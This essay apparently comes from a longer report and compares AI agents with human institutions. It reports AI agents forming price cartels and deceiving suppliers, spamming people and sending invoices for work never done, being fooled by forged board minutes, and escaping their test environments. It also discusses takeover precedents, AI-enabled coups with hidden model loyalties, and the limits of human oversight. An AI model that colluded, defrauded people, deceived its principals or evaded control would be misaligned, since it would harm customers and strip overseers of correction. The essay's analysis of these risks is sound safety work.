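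The conduct of Claude models changed sharply from one version to the next. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as better behaved than its predecessors, which had been deceptive and power-seeking, and Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards their behaviour. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. A firm that replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 could therefore change its attitude to price-fixing overnight, which few human firms could do, though the next update might reverse the change.

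A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It was partly right, since the designers had planned for both. But it placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and finished twelfth. The result is therefore a poor guide to how the model would handle a market it took to be real.

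### Three days in the real market

Two groups have given agents real money. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours the agents had no revenue and had spent about $360 on purchases, and running them had cost about $2,800. Most chose to sleep for much of the time, one for more than 40 hours without a break.

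Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them so much spam that someone started a public thread to complain. Qwen 3.8 also sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled them all. Within three days, the agents had run into two restraints that the vending simulation left out: a damaged reputation and companies that could cut them off. Qwen responded by looking for a channel that was still open, as a human fraudster might.

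In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* set stricter rules. Models could not contact strangers to make sales, and they had to deliver products within a day. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses lost the least, $89 on average, but sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2's made 11 sales in total and lost an average of $203, while Gemini 4 Neon's made one sale and lost an average of $256.

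A model that did nothing would have won. But most human founders would also lose money in their first three days, when they are paying for advertising and have no regular customers. Neither experiment included human founders. The results show that current agents can't reliably make quick profits from nothing, but they don't show how agents compare with firms.

### An AI shopkeeper and its supervisor

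Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs let a version of Claude, called Claudius, run a small shop that began in Anthropic's lunchroom. In the first phase Claudius worked alone and lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, which let it always see what it had paid for an item and collect a customer's money before placing an order. Under a new procedure, Claudius also had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, whereas earlier it had quoted a low price and an optimistic date on the spot. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic.

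Claudius also got a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash. Seymour set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop all its revenue on those sales. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

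By those figures, Seymour approved about 89 per cent of the requests. In Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, a second evaluator who approves good and bad requests alike at that rate rejects only 11 per cent of the bad ones, along with 11 per cent of the good ones. Seymour may have been somewhat better at telling good requests from bad ones, but it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. On some nights the two agents talked until morning, drifting from business to "eternal transcendence".

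The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Seymour, and gives more credit to the procedures. It concludes that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists act as a kind of institutional memory. A third agent, Clothius, also helped by taking over custom clothing and other merchandise, while Claudius concentrated on food and drink. Rules, records and separate roles seem to have improved the shop, while a supervisor with no independent judgement added little.

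The evidence is suggestive at best, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period and its staff had grown tired of haggling with Claudius.

Some problems remained. An engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. US law has banned onion futures since 1958, and Seymour dropped the plan only when another employee pointed this out. When a man reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire him as a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the new manager's name, Claudius came to believe that an employee called Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive.

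Anthropic's human staff corrected each of these mistakes. They knew the law, noticed the unauthorised job offer and gave the top job back to Seymour. Claudius was working inside a human institution, which provided the checks that Seymour did not.

### Forged papers and human firms

Anthropic then invited journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* to test the shop in their newsroom. The agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism reports that such purchases ruined the business. In the newspaper's account, reporters first persuaded Claudius to make everything free. After Seymour arrived to impose discipline, a reporter produced forged board minutes and a document that described the shop as a company formed to bring fun to the newspaper's staff. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's authority and stopped all sales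 for profit. Claudius consulted Seymour, both accepted the papers, and the goods were free again.

Seymour could have refused, but it had no independent way to check whether the board existed, although it could have asked Andon Labs. A human manager would probably have phoned a director, but human firms also fall for forged instructions. Between 2013 and 2015 a Lithuanian, Evaldas Rimasauskas, took more than $100 million from Google and Facebook by posing as one of their hardware suppliers, using forged invoices, contracts and letters. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of the finance chief and other colleagues.

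These cases do not show that AI and human firms are equally gullible. Fraudsters approach a great many companies, and the companies that refuse seldom make the news. The newsroom shop, by contrast, had dozens of clever people trying to fool it for amusement. A fair comparison would send the same forgeries to shops run by people and shops run by agents, and count how many of each complied.

After Rimasauskas defrauded Google and Facebook, the companies recovered most of their money and a US court sent him to prison, so police, banks and judges repaired part of the damage that the companies' own checks had failed to prevent. An AI-run firm could use the same police and courts. But a document that fools Claudius has a good chance of fooling every other shop that runs on the same model, whereas accountants at different companies may not all fall for the same letter.

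Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the newsroom test with the models of late 2026. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs has since opened AI-run stores and cafes. In the simulated market, the typical failing has changed. GPT-5.1 did badly because it trusted its suppliers too much. In one case it paid before it had a confirmed order, and the supplier turned out to have closed. By September 2026, several models were deceiving others instead. This suggests that newer agents are better at hard bargaining, but simulated suppliers are a much easier test than a reporter with forged minutes and plenty of time.

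### Which tasks a team of agents does better

Project Vend changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of organisation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, holding the instructions, tools and computing budget constant. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns tasks and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team combines a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents.

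The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, team and task. The table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent, so a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent appears as +81 per cent.

| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
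| Common office tasks | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-style game | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read regulatory filings while another searches the news, and a coordinator then combines what they find. A single agent did these searches one after another and ran out of room before it had covered enough.

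In the planning game, each step depends on the one before. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and everyone could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did useful work, and the others used up the team's budget on messages.

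An early version of the study covered only the first two tasks in the table, the office tasks and the planning game, with 180 combinations. The headline gains and losses have barely changed since then, but teams improved results little or not at all on the two tasks added later. The statistical model that predicts performance from features of the team and task now explains 37 per cent of the variation, down from about half in the early version, although it still picks the best arrangement for 87 per cent of unseen combinations.

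The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. An estimate based on the records of the agents' work put error amplification much higher, at 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams, but it concerns the extra work that coordination failures cause, not failed tasks. The study's design also put the independent teams at a disadvantage, because nobody compared or voted on their answers.

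Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If that pattern holds, teams should become less useful as individual models improve, at least with a fixed budget. But an organisation that hires more people normally spends more in total, and an AI company could do the same when it adds agents. The tasks also had no opponents, and a catastrophic failure counted no more than a small one. Institutions are supposed to help most where there are opponents and some failures are much worse than others.

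### A team with vetoes

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies more of an institution's structure. Their company, Isotopes AI, sells the system, which analyses data using more than 50 agents. Planners decide what to do, executors write and run the code, and critics judge the results against standards set in advance. An agent that writes code can't approve it. Any critic can veto work in its own field, and critics run on different models from the agents whose work they judge. If the critics keep rejecting the work, the system returns the question to the human user.

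Of 522 sessions with customers, 130 passed at the first attempt. Critics that checked code and charts sent work back in the rest, and 344 of those sessions then succeeded. Another 7 succeeded after a final critic's review, and users rejected the remaining 41. The overall success rate was 92.1 per cent. In the sessions that needed corrections, the extra attempts accounted for 38.6 per cent of the cost and 21.8 per cent of the processing time.

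A session counted as a success unless the user rejected the result, so one with a wrong total that nobody noticed would also count as a success. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues could not measure how often critics rejected correct work. They multiplied the failure rates of the successive layers and got 7.8 per cent, close to the 7.9 per cent of sessions that users rejected. The match is not evidence that the layers fail independently, because the rates come from the same sessions.

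The first layer of critics dealt with 88 per cent of the sessions that reached it, while the final critic dealt with only 15 per cent of those that reached it. Many of the remaining errors were misunderstandings of what the customer wanted, which the critics had no way to detect. An opponent would look for such errors. The nearest evidence on sabotage is an experiment cited in the paper, in which Huang and colleagues planted faulty agents, some of them malicious, in differently organised teams. A hierarchical team lost 5.5 per cent of its performance, while two other arrangements lost 10.5 and 23.7 per cent.

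Even with these reservations, the critics were a more serious check than Seymour Cash. They applied fixed standards and usually ran on a different model, whereas Seymour ran on the same model as its subordinate, had sales targets to meet and had wide discretion over exceptions. The quality of checks can therefore vary between AI organisations, as it does between human ones.

### Whether copies count as an institution

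A benchmark that counts the institutions supporting human experts should also count the copies an AI can run, because otherwise it compares an organised group with a single agent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. This is because training a model takes far more computing power than running it.

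The objection is right that an institution, which draws on many people, should be compared with whatever AI organisation the same money could buy. Copies are already cheap to run. A simulated year of running the vending machine costs about $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so a thousand copies would cost about $104,000, less than many firms pay one manager.

But many copies of a model do not by themselves make an organisation. A large crowd lost easily to Karpov at chess, while the crowd that troubled Kasparov also had advisers, a forum and a shared record of what it had tried. Copies of one model also lack independence because they largely make the same errors.

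It is easier to give agents separate interests. The agents in the arena had separate bank balances and behaved like rivals, undercutting one another and breaking truces. Yet Opus 5 also tried to form a cartel in every game, so opposed interests did not make the agents check one another for the customers' benefit. Human firms collude too, which is why countries have competition authorities. An AI organisation would need a similar authority, and another copy of the same model may be a poor choice for that role.

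Outside accountability may be the hardest feature of human institutions to copy. An auditor who approves false accounts can lose her licence or go to prison, which gives her a reason to resist pressure. If an agent approves false accounts, its owner can switch it off, but a replacement running on the same model will have the same weaknesses. A court can instead hold the owner responsible, which gives the owner a reason to install better checks but doesn't give the agent a reason to resist pressure.

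Copies also have advantages that no human staff can match. Thousands of them can review different documents at once and report within minutes. They can share a memory, so what one copy learns can reach all the others immediately, whereas aviation took about fifteen years to turn its understanding of windshear into rules and training. An owner can test a new procedure on a thousand copies overnight and discard it the next morning.

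A shared memory spreads mistakes as quickly as lessons. Suppose that each of 100 shops has a 1 per cent chance each month of accepting a forged policy that makes all its goods free. If the shops keep separate records, an average of one shop a month will accept a forgery. If they share a memory and nobody reviews what goes into it, one shop's mistake affects all 100, and there is a 63 per cent chance of that each month. Requiring a separate agent to confirm each new policy with the owner would reduce the risk but slow the sharing.

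So the objection removes one unfair advantage from the human side, but it doesn't establish that AI organisations already have what makes institutions resilient. That has to be judged by their performance. The financial-analysis teams did well on their task, but the planning teams did worse than a single agent. Karnofsky's own argument requires less, since it concerns whether a population of AIs with a common aim could overpower humanity. Copies that think alike could have an advantage in doing that, because they would disagree less.

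### The charge of moving the goalposts

A critic could say that the institutional benchmark is an excuse. People first compared AI with experts, and now that it matches many of them, they want it to match institutions such as the CIA. The history of forecasting partly supports this criticism, since the human standard has already moved from pundits to superforecasters and then to teams of superforecasters.

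Some people chose early to compare AI with groups rather than individual experts, a harder standard that could prove them wrong, so they are not moving the goalposts. Barak and Edelman were comparing whole firms in 2022, when AI was still far behind the best forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor named "teams of humans" in a prediction they made before the bots drew level with Metaculus's professionals, and that prediction now looks doubtful.

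The charge is fairer when "institution" has no fixed meaning. If an AI beats a firm, someone can answer that the market is the real institution, and if it beats the market, they can answer that the market depends on courts, so no result would ever count. The institutional benchmark also does not suit an AI that would only join an agency's staff.

A fair test would specify the organisation and the job before anyone saw the results. For an office shop, a human team and a group of agents could each run the shop for a year with the same budget, the same customers and the same reporters trying to trick them. Both sides could consult a lawyer and call the police. The judges would count money lost to fraud and illegal contracts as well as profit. If the agents won, they would have shown that they could replace the people who run an office shop. Anyone who then objected that they had not beaten a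 supermarket chain would be changing the test after seeing the results.

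## What an AI would have to overcome to defeat or replace an institution

Defeating an institution takes different abilities from running one. An AI trying to defeat an institution has to get past its redundancy, checks and error correction, and being cleverer than the staff helps more with some of these than with others.

### Requirements for an opponent

An opponent facing a redundant system needs a weakness that all its parts share. Searching for one mostly takes reasoning, and a capable AI can study more designs and rules than any human team. But if the backups are different enough to share no weakness, reasoning isn't enough. The opponent then has to disable each backup separately before anyone reacts, which takes resources and usually physical means.

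An AI can get past an institution's checks only if the people who could refuse cooperate or are absent. Greater skill at persuasion and deception helps a great deal when several people must all agree. Suppose five officials decide independently. An AI with a 50 per cent chance of winning over each official gets all five only 3 per cent of the time, while one with a 90 per cent chance gets all five 59 per cent of the time. If three of the posts have disappeared, even the less persuasive AI succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Skill has limits, because an official with her own source of information may discover the deception, and bribes and threats require money or force.

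To overcome an institution's ability to correct errors, an AI must do harm faster than the institution can repair it. Reasoning can help the AI hide the harm or choose a place from which it will spread, but it can't do much to speed up work that depends on factories, transport or people following orders. A long plan also gives defenders more chances to notice. If each step carries an independent 5 per cent risk of discovery, defenders will discover a 20-step plan 64 per cent of the time. They can then disconnect a machine or freeze an account without outthinking whoever is using it.

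### A flaw that two years of review missed

Cryptography has already tested some of these requirements. A digital signature scheme lets a computer confirm that a message or website is genuine. Large quantum computers, if built, could break most of the schemes now in use. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore asked cryptographers for additional schemes that would resist quantum attacks.

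NIST had already chosen signature schemes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For redundancy, it mainly wanted the additional schemes to rest on other mathematics, according to slides in PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025). Another lattice scheme would have to perform much better than the existing ones or be substantially more secure. NIST accepted 40 candidates, cut them to 14 in 2024, and narrowed them to nine in May 2026 after 18 more months of evaluation (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). The nine came from four branches of mathematics, which *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) likens to insurance against a breakthrough in one of them. HAWK was the only lattice scheme left, and its main attraction was efficiency.

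In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a much faster attack on HAWK. Claude Mythos Preview found it in about 60 hours, for about $100,000 in usage costs. The one researcher who worked with the model was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

To break HAWK, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make this far easier by roughly halving the number of dimensions to search, but they had not found one that could be used against HAWK. Mythos found one, and redundancy helped the attack. One of its agents rejected the idea too soon, but a second agent worked out how to use it.

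The expected work of breaking a small version of HAWK, which its designers had set as a challenge, fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the published program should recover a key in under four hours on a 96-core server. The versions meant for real use remained impractical to break. For the smaller of them, the expected work fell from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸, which would still take about ten million years on a machine doing a billion billion steps a second.

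The day after Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, the scheme's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme. Doubling the parameters would have restored HAWK's strength but made it too inefficient to compete. Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June, so the correction took at least four weeks.

Two rounds of expert review had missed the flaw, but the designers withdrew HAWK before anyone relied on it. NIST also still had eight other candidates, and the attack does not work on them. Comparing 60 hours with two years makes the reviewers look worse than they were. They had dozens of schemes to examine, and nobody knows how many hours they spent on HAWK. The 60 hours also leaves out that several agents were working on it at the same time. Human cryptographers have found flaws late too. In an earlier NIST competition, they broke a candidate called SIKE with an attack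 that took an hour to run on a laptop.

The correction also depended on the finder wanting to report the flaw. A hostile government would have had good reason to keep it secret and improve the attack while the world adopted HAWK.

Finding flaws may soon be quicker than checking them. Mythos spent about a week on a faster attack against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone could run the program on the challenge version, recover a key and see whether NIST's software accepted a message signed with it.

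Mythos could test an idea on a computer, see it fail and move on to another. Politics and war rarely allow this. Someone who wants to split an alliance can only try the plan on the alliance itself, and a failed attempt would alert its members. Mythos's success is therefore strong evidence about adversarial problems whose answers can be checked, but weak evidence about how an AI would fare against a foreign ministry.

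### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

HAWK was only a proposal, but on 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept the methods secret. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

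Three days earlier, the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, had responded in a statement with two other agencies. They judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that an executive order had already moved the federal deadline for the changeover from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadlines from several years away to the first half of 2027.

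Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its target of finishing the most important work by the start of 2031. Its chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He did not expect criminals to be able to use it, and said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic.

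Aviation wrote its rules on windshear after hundreds of people had died. Here, the institutions began a correction before any known attack, partly because quantum computers had given them a reason to start years ago. But two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so others could too, and some of them would not tell anyone.

Some of the harm may also be impossible to repair. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A rule proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows who is at risk. Data are exposed if

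years until the changeover + years the data must stay secret > years until someone can break the old encryption.

If a hospital needs four years to switch to new encryption and must keep its records private for 30, it is exposed if anyone breaks the old encryption within 34 years. Switching sooner protects records it hasn't sent yet, but not copies that someone has already taken.

Repair is also slower than discovery because part of the work is physical. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that owners may be unable to update the security functions of some equipment after buying it. If they can't, they will have to replace the equipment, which takes money and technicians however quickly an AI can design new software.

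The new standards may also need replacing one day. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the lattice mathematics behind two of them. It falls far short of breaking either, but a better attack of the same kind could weaken both at once. Otto reports that the NSA's advice gives the ability to replace an algorithm as much importance as the algorithm's strength. A system that allows replacement can survive a poor choice of algorithm if somebody finds the mistake in time.

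### Repairs under time pressure

Faster correction also has drawbacks. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a week in November when outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. A network fault at the FAA also stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. Officials found no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

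They did blame one of the outages on repairs. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not restarted properly after patching, including some at the NSA. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, which came partly from a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.

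According to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in one month, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier. If each patch had a one in a thousand chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one doing so would be 6 per cent with 60 patches and 70 per cent with 1,200. The risk per patch is probably higher when staff are in a hurry. One security executive said that emergency patches are often installed within hours, without the full round of tests.

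An organisation can still be right to install a patch without testing it first. Suppose ten days of testing would remove a 4 per cent chance of an outage that does 10 units of damage, preventing an expected 0.4 units. If attackers have a 1 per cent chance of using the flaw during those ten days and would do 100 units of damage, waiting adds an expected 1 unit, so the organisation should patch immediately. If their chance is only 0.1 per cent, waiting adds 0.1 units, and it should test first. Of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have used 1,363, or 1.4 per cent. Rushing every repair would therefore be a mistake, but defenders can't always tell which flaws attackers will choose.

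Releasing a patch can also help attackers. The Associated Press cites a Google report that criminals use AI to study patches and work out which flaws they fix. Anyone who tests a patch before installing it therefore gives attackers time to learn how to exploit the unpatched version.

Institutions have been slower to deal with the conduct of AI systems themselves. During 2026, AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems without anyone intending it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent one of these incidents. The NCSC issued a statement in August. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and called for collective action (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire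 cyber threat warning*, 2026).

A company's report on its own delay is a useful diagnosis, but practice still has to change. AI companies release new models every few months, so if AI rules took as long to write as aviation's windshear rules, they would describe systems that nobody used any more.

### Small forces that conquered empires

Those incidents were accidents, and none threatened a government. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, took examples of deliberate conquest from the sixteenth century in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020).

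Kokotajlo argues that an AI with few resources and a moderate advantage might take over more easily than people assume. His evidence is the conquests of Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. In 1532 Pizarro and 168 men ambushed and captured Atahualpa, the Inca emperor. Albuquerque seized several of the most important ports on the Indian Ocean for Portugal in less than a decade. Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors' technology was better than their enemies', but not by a huge margin. They also knew little about the places they attacked, and they quarrelled among themselves.

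Historians have criticised the picture of a few hundred Europeans defeating an empire. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) stresses the role of local allies and disease. Cortés fought alongside tens of thousands of allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, killing hundreds, and the survivors recovered in Tlaxcala. Smallpox then spread through the capital and killed its new ruler, Cuitláhuac, before Cortés returned to besiege the city.

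Pizarro arrived as a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother Huáscar was ending. The war had followed the death of the previous emperor, who may have died in an epidemic that reached Peru before the Spaniards did. Some of Huáscar's supporters joined Pizarro, as did peoples the Incas had conquered. After commenters raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such takeovers might need a time of chaos and disruption.

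Albuquerque supports his argument better, since disease gave the Portuguese no comparable advantage in Asia. But Albuquerque took ports and controlled sea routes, and he did not overthrow the great inland states. Looking only at successful conquerors also makes conquest seem more likely to succeed than it was. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico alive.

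The Aztecs and Incas learned from their mistakes, but by the time they adapted, the Spaniards had reinforcements and more allies. The Aztecs expelled Cortés within eight months of his entering their capital. Smallpox then killed people faster than the city could recover. Inca troops worked out how to trap Spanish cavalry in mountain passes and besieged Cusco in 1536, and an independent Inca state lasted until 1572. A check on orders from a captured ruler might have saved the Inca empire. While Atahualpa was a prisoner, he kept giving orders that suited his captors, and his generals held back from attacking.

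An AI wouldn't bring smallpox, as the Spanish did to Mexico, but it could find rival governments that each hoped to use it against the other. The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons to help the Spanish against the Aztecs, their old enemy, and Spain ended up ruling both. But the Aztecs had no ships or cannon, whereas the human defenders Barak and Edelman imagine would have AI too. The precedents make a takeover by a small force harder to dismiss, but they also suggest that such a force needs a divided opponent or some source of damage besides its own cleverness.

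### Replacement from within

An AI would meet less resistance in an institution that had already replaced most of its people with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control through this kind of replacement, without any AI attacking anyone.

Governments and companies serve people partly because of elections and laws, and partly because they need people. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers who will obey. A company needs staff, who can resign, and customers, who mostly live on wages. As AI takes over more of the work, ordinary people have less to withhold. Competition drives this, because firms that keep expensive employees lose business to firms that replace them with AI. Firms that profit can then lobby for rules that make further automation easier. All of this can happen even if each decision is reasonable for the person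 who makes it and citizens keep all their formal rights.

Many countries that live on oil give their citizens little say, which is some evidence that rulers listen less when they depend less on taxpayers. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it stayed one. Perhaps strong institutions can survive when rulers lose one reason to listen to people, though AI might remove several at once, including the need for human soldiers.

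Pensioners complicate the argument because they produce little, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them. But pensioners have allies in the workers who expect to retire one day, and a population that had stopped working altogether would have no such allies.

A sceptic can also object that if AI systems do what their users want, people can ask them to warn of any loss of influence and help prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that it isn't enough for each system to serve its own user. A manager may understand the warning and still automate because her competitors have. This reply is strongest where competition is fierce, but courts don't lose cases to cheaper rivals, so a country could decide to keep human judges and bear the cost. The paper describes how people might lose influence but can't establish how quickly this would happen, or whether they would stop it in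 a few roles they cared about.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about people who would use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed help from many people. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to take control in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

Davidson and colleagues fear that AI could make such refusals impossible. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey them personally. A developer might hide a loyalty to one person inside a model, which might pass that loyalty on to the systems it helps build. A small group might keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning and weapons design.

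Suppose a coup needs twenty units and fails if any one of them refuses. If each unit has a human commander with a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the coup fails 88 per cent of the time. If copies of a single AI model control all twenty units and always decide alike, there is in effect only one decision, so a 10 per cent chance of refusing means the coup fails only 10 per cent of the time.

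The same uniformity could protect a constitution. If developers trained the model to reject unlawful orders and the training worked 99 per cent of the time, the coup would fail 99 per cent of the time, which is better than the human commanders managed. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to powerful systems. Buying models from several companies should also help, because a traitor at one company can't easily plant a hidden loyalty in another's models. It would help less against honest mistakes, which models from different companies often share.

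Practical obstacles make an AI-enabled coup less likely soon. Armies adopt new equipment slowly, officers whom a leader plans to replace have good reason to resist him, and software can't occupy a parliament building without many robots or people willing to help. These obstacles weaken as armies automate. An elected leader could also automate one ministry at a time, with a lawful and sensible reason for each, so that no officer ever received an order he clearly ought to refuse.

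### Overseers who cannot judge the work

Keeping people in their posts is of limited use if they can't tell whether the AI is doing well. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled think at roughly the same level.

Rost uses a central bank as a comparison. Legislators can look at what the bank does, make its governor explain, and eventually replace the governor. These powers work separately, so even if the bank is secretive, legislators and their own economists can question the governor and see whether inflation met its target. If an AI far more capable than any legislator ran the bank, legislators might read its reasoning without following it and hear explanations they couldn't test. They would hesitate to remove it because they couldn't tell whether it had failed. Rost concludes that the three powers would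 weaken together, since all depend on the overseers' ability to judge the work.

Adding more overseers with the same limits would not help, and giving them their own source of information would help only if they could interpret it.

Rost makes a philosophical argument about a hypothetical superintelligence and assumes for simplicity that there is only one. He accepts that several systems with different goals might check one another. People can also judge some results without understanding how anyone reached them. Cryptographers could see that the HAWK attack worked because it produced a working key, and shoppers know when prices have doubled. But Rost warns that a sufficiently capable system could influence the measures by which people judge it. Overseers would therefore need measures it couldn't manipulate, which may not exist in an unverifiable domain.

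### Institutions that use AI themselves

Institutions can also use AI to strengthen their defences. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who now works for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls AI a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers and says it helps companies find ten times as many flaws. Justin Cappos, a professor of computer security at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is still not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. They may both be right, since companies still have to fix the flaws that AI helps them find.

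Defenders can also examine a system before anyone else sees it. Anthropic expects that cryptographers who attack their own designs with AI will produce stronger standards. HAWK's designers could have learned of the flaw years earlier with a model like Mythos.

If AI improves attackers and defenders equally, a program may become less safe before it becomes much safer. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, that attackers and defenders search independently, and that defenders repair everything they find. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss. If each side finds 20 per cent of the flaws, attackers can use 16. If AI raises that share to 50 per cent, they can use 25, and at 95 per cent about 5. If both sides use the same model and therefore find the same flaws, attackers can use almost none, so shared blind spots can sometimes help defenders.

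Defenders don't repair every weakness they find, and some are much slower than others. Martin reports that British users whose devices update automatically will get the new encryption without doing anything. But a security executive quoted by Otto expects the most trouble at organisations that run critical infrastructure with little money and few staff. An opponent could target those organisations instead of well-defended ones.

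AI strengthens a check most safely when it gives better information to someone who keeps the power to refuse. An auditor who reads a random 5 per cent of a company's invoices has a 5 per cent chance of seeing a single forged one. If an AI reads them all for her and recognises four forgeries in five, her chance of catching it rises to 80 per cent. If the company then dismissed her and let the AI approve the accounts alone, the AI would catch forgeries just as often until a forger learned which ones it missed and sent only those. An auditor still in her post might catch one of these by telephoning the supplier.
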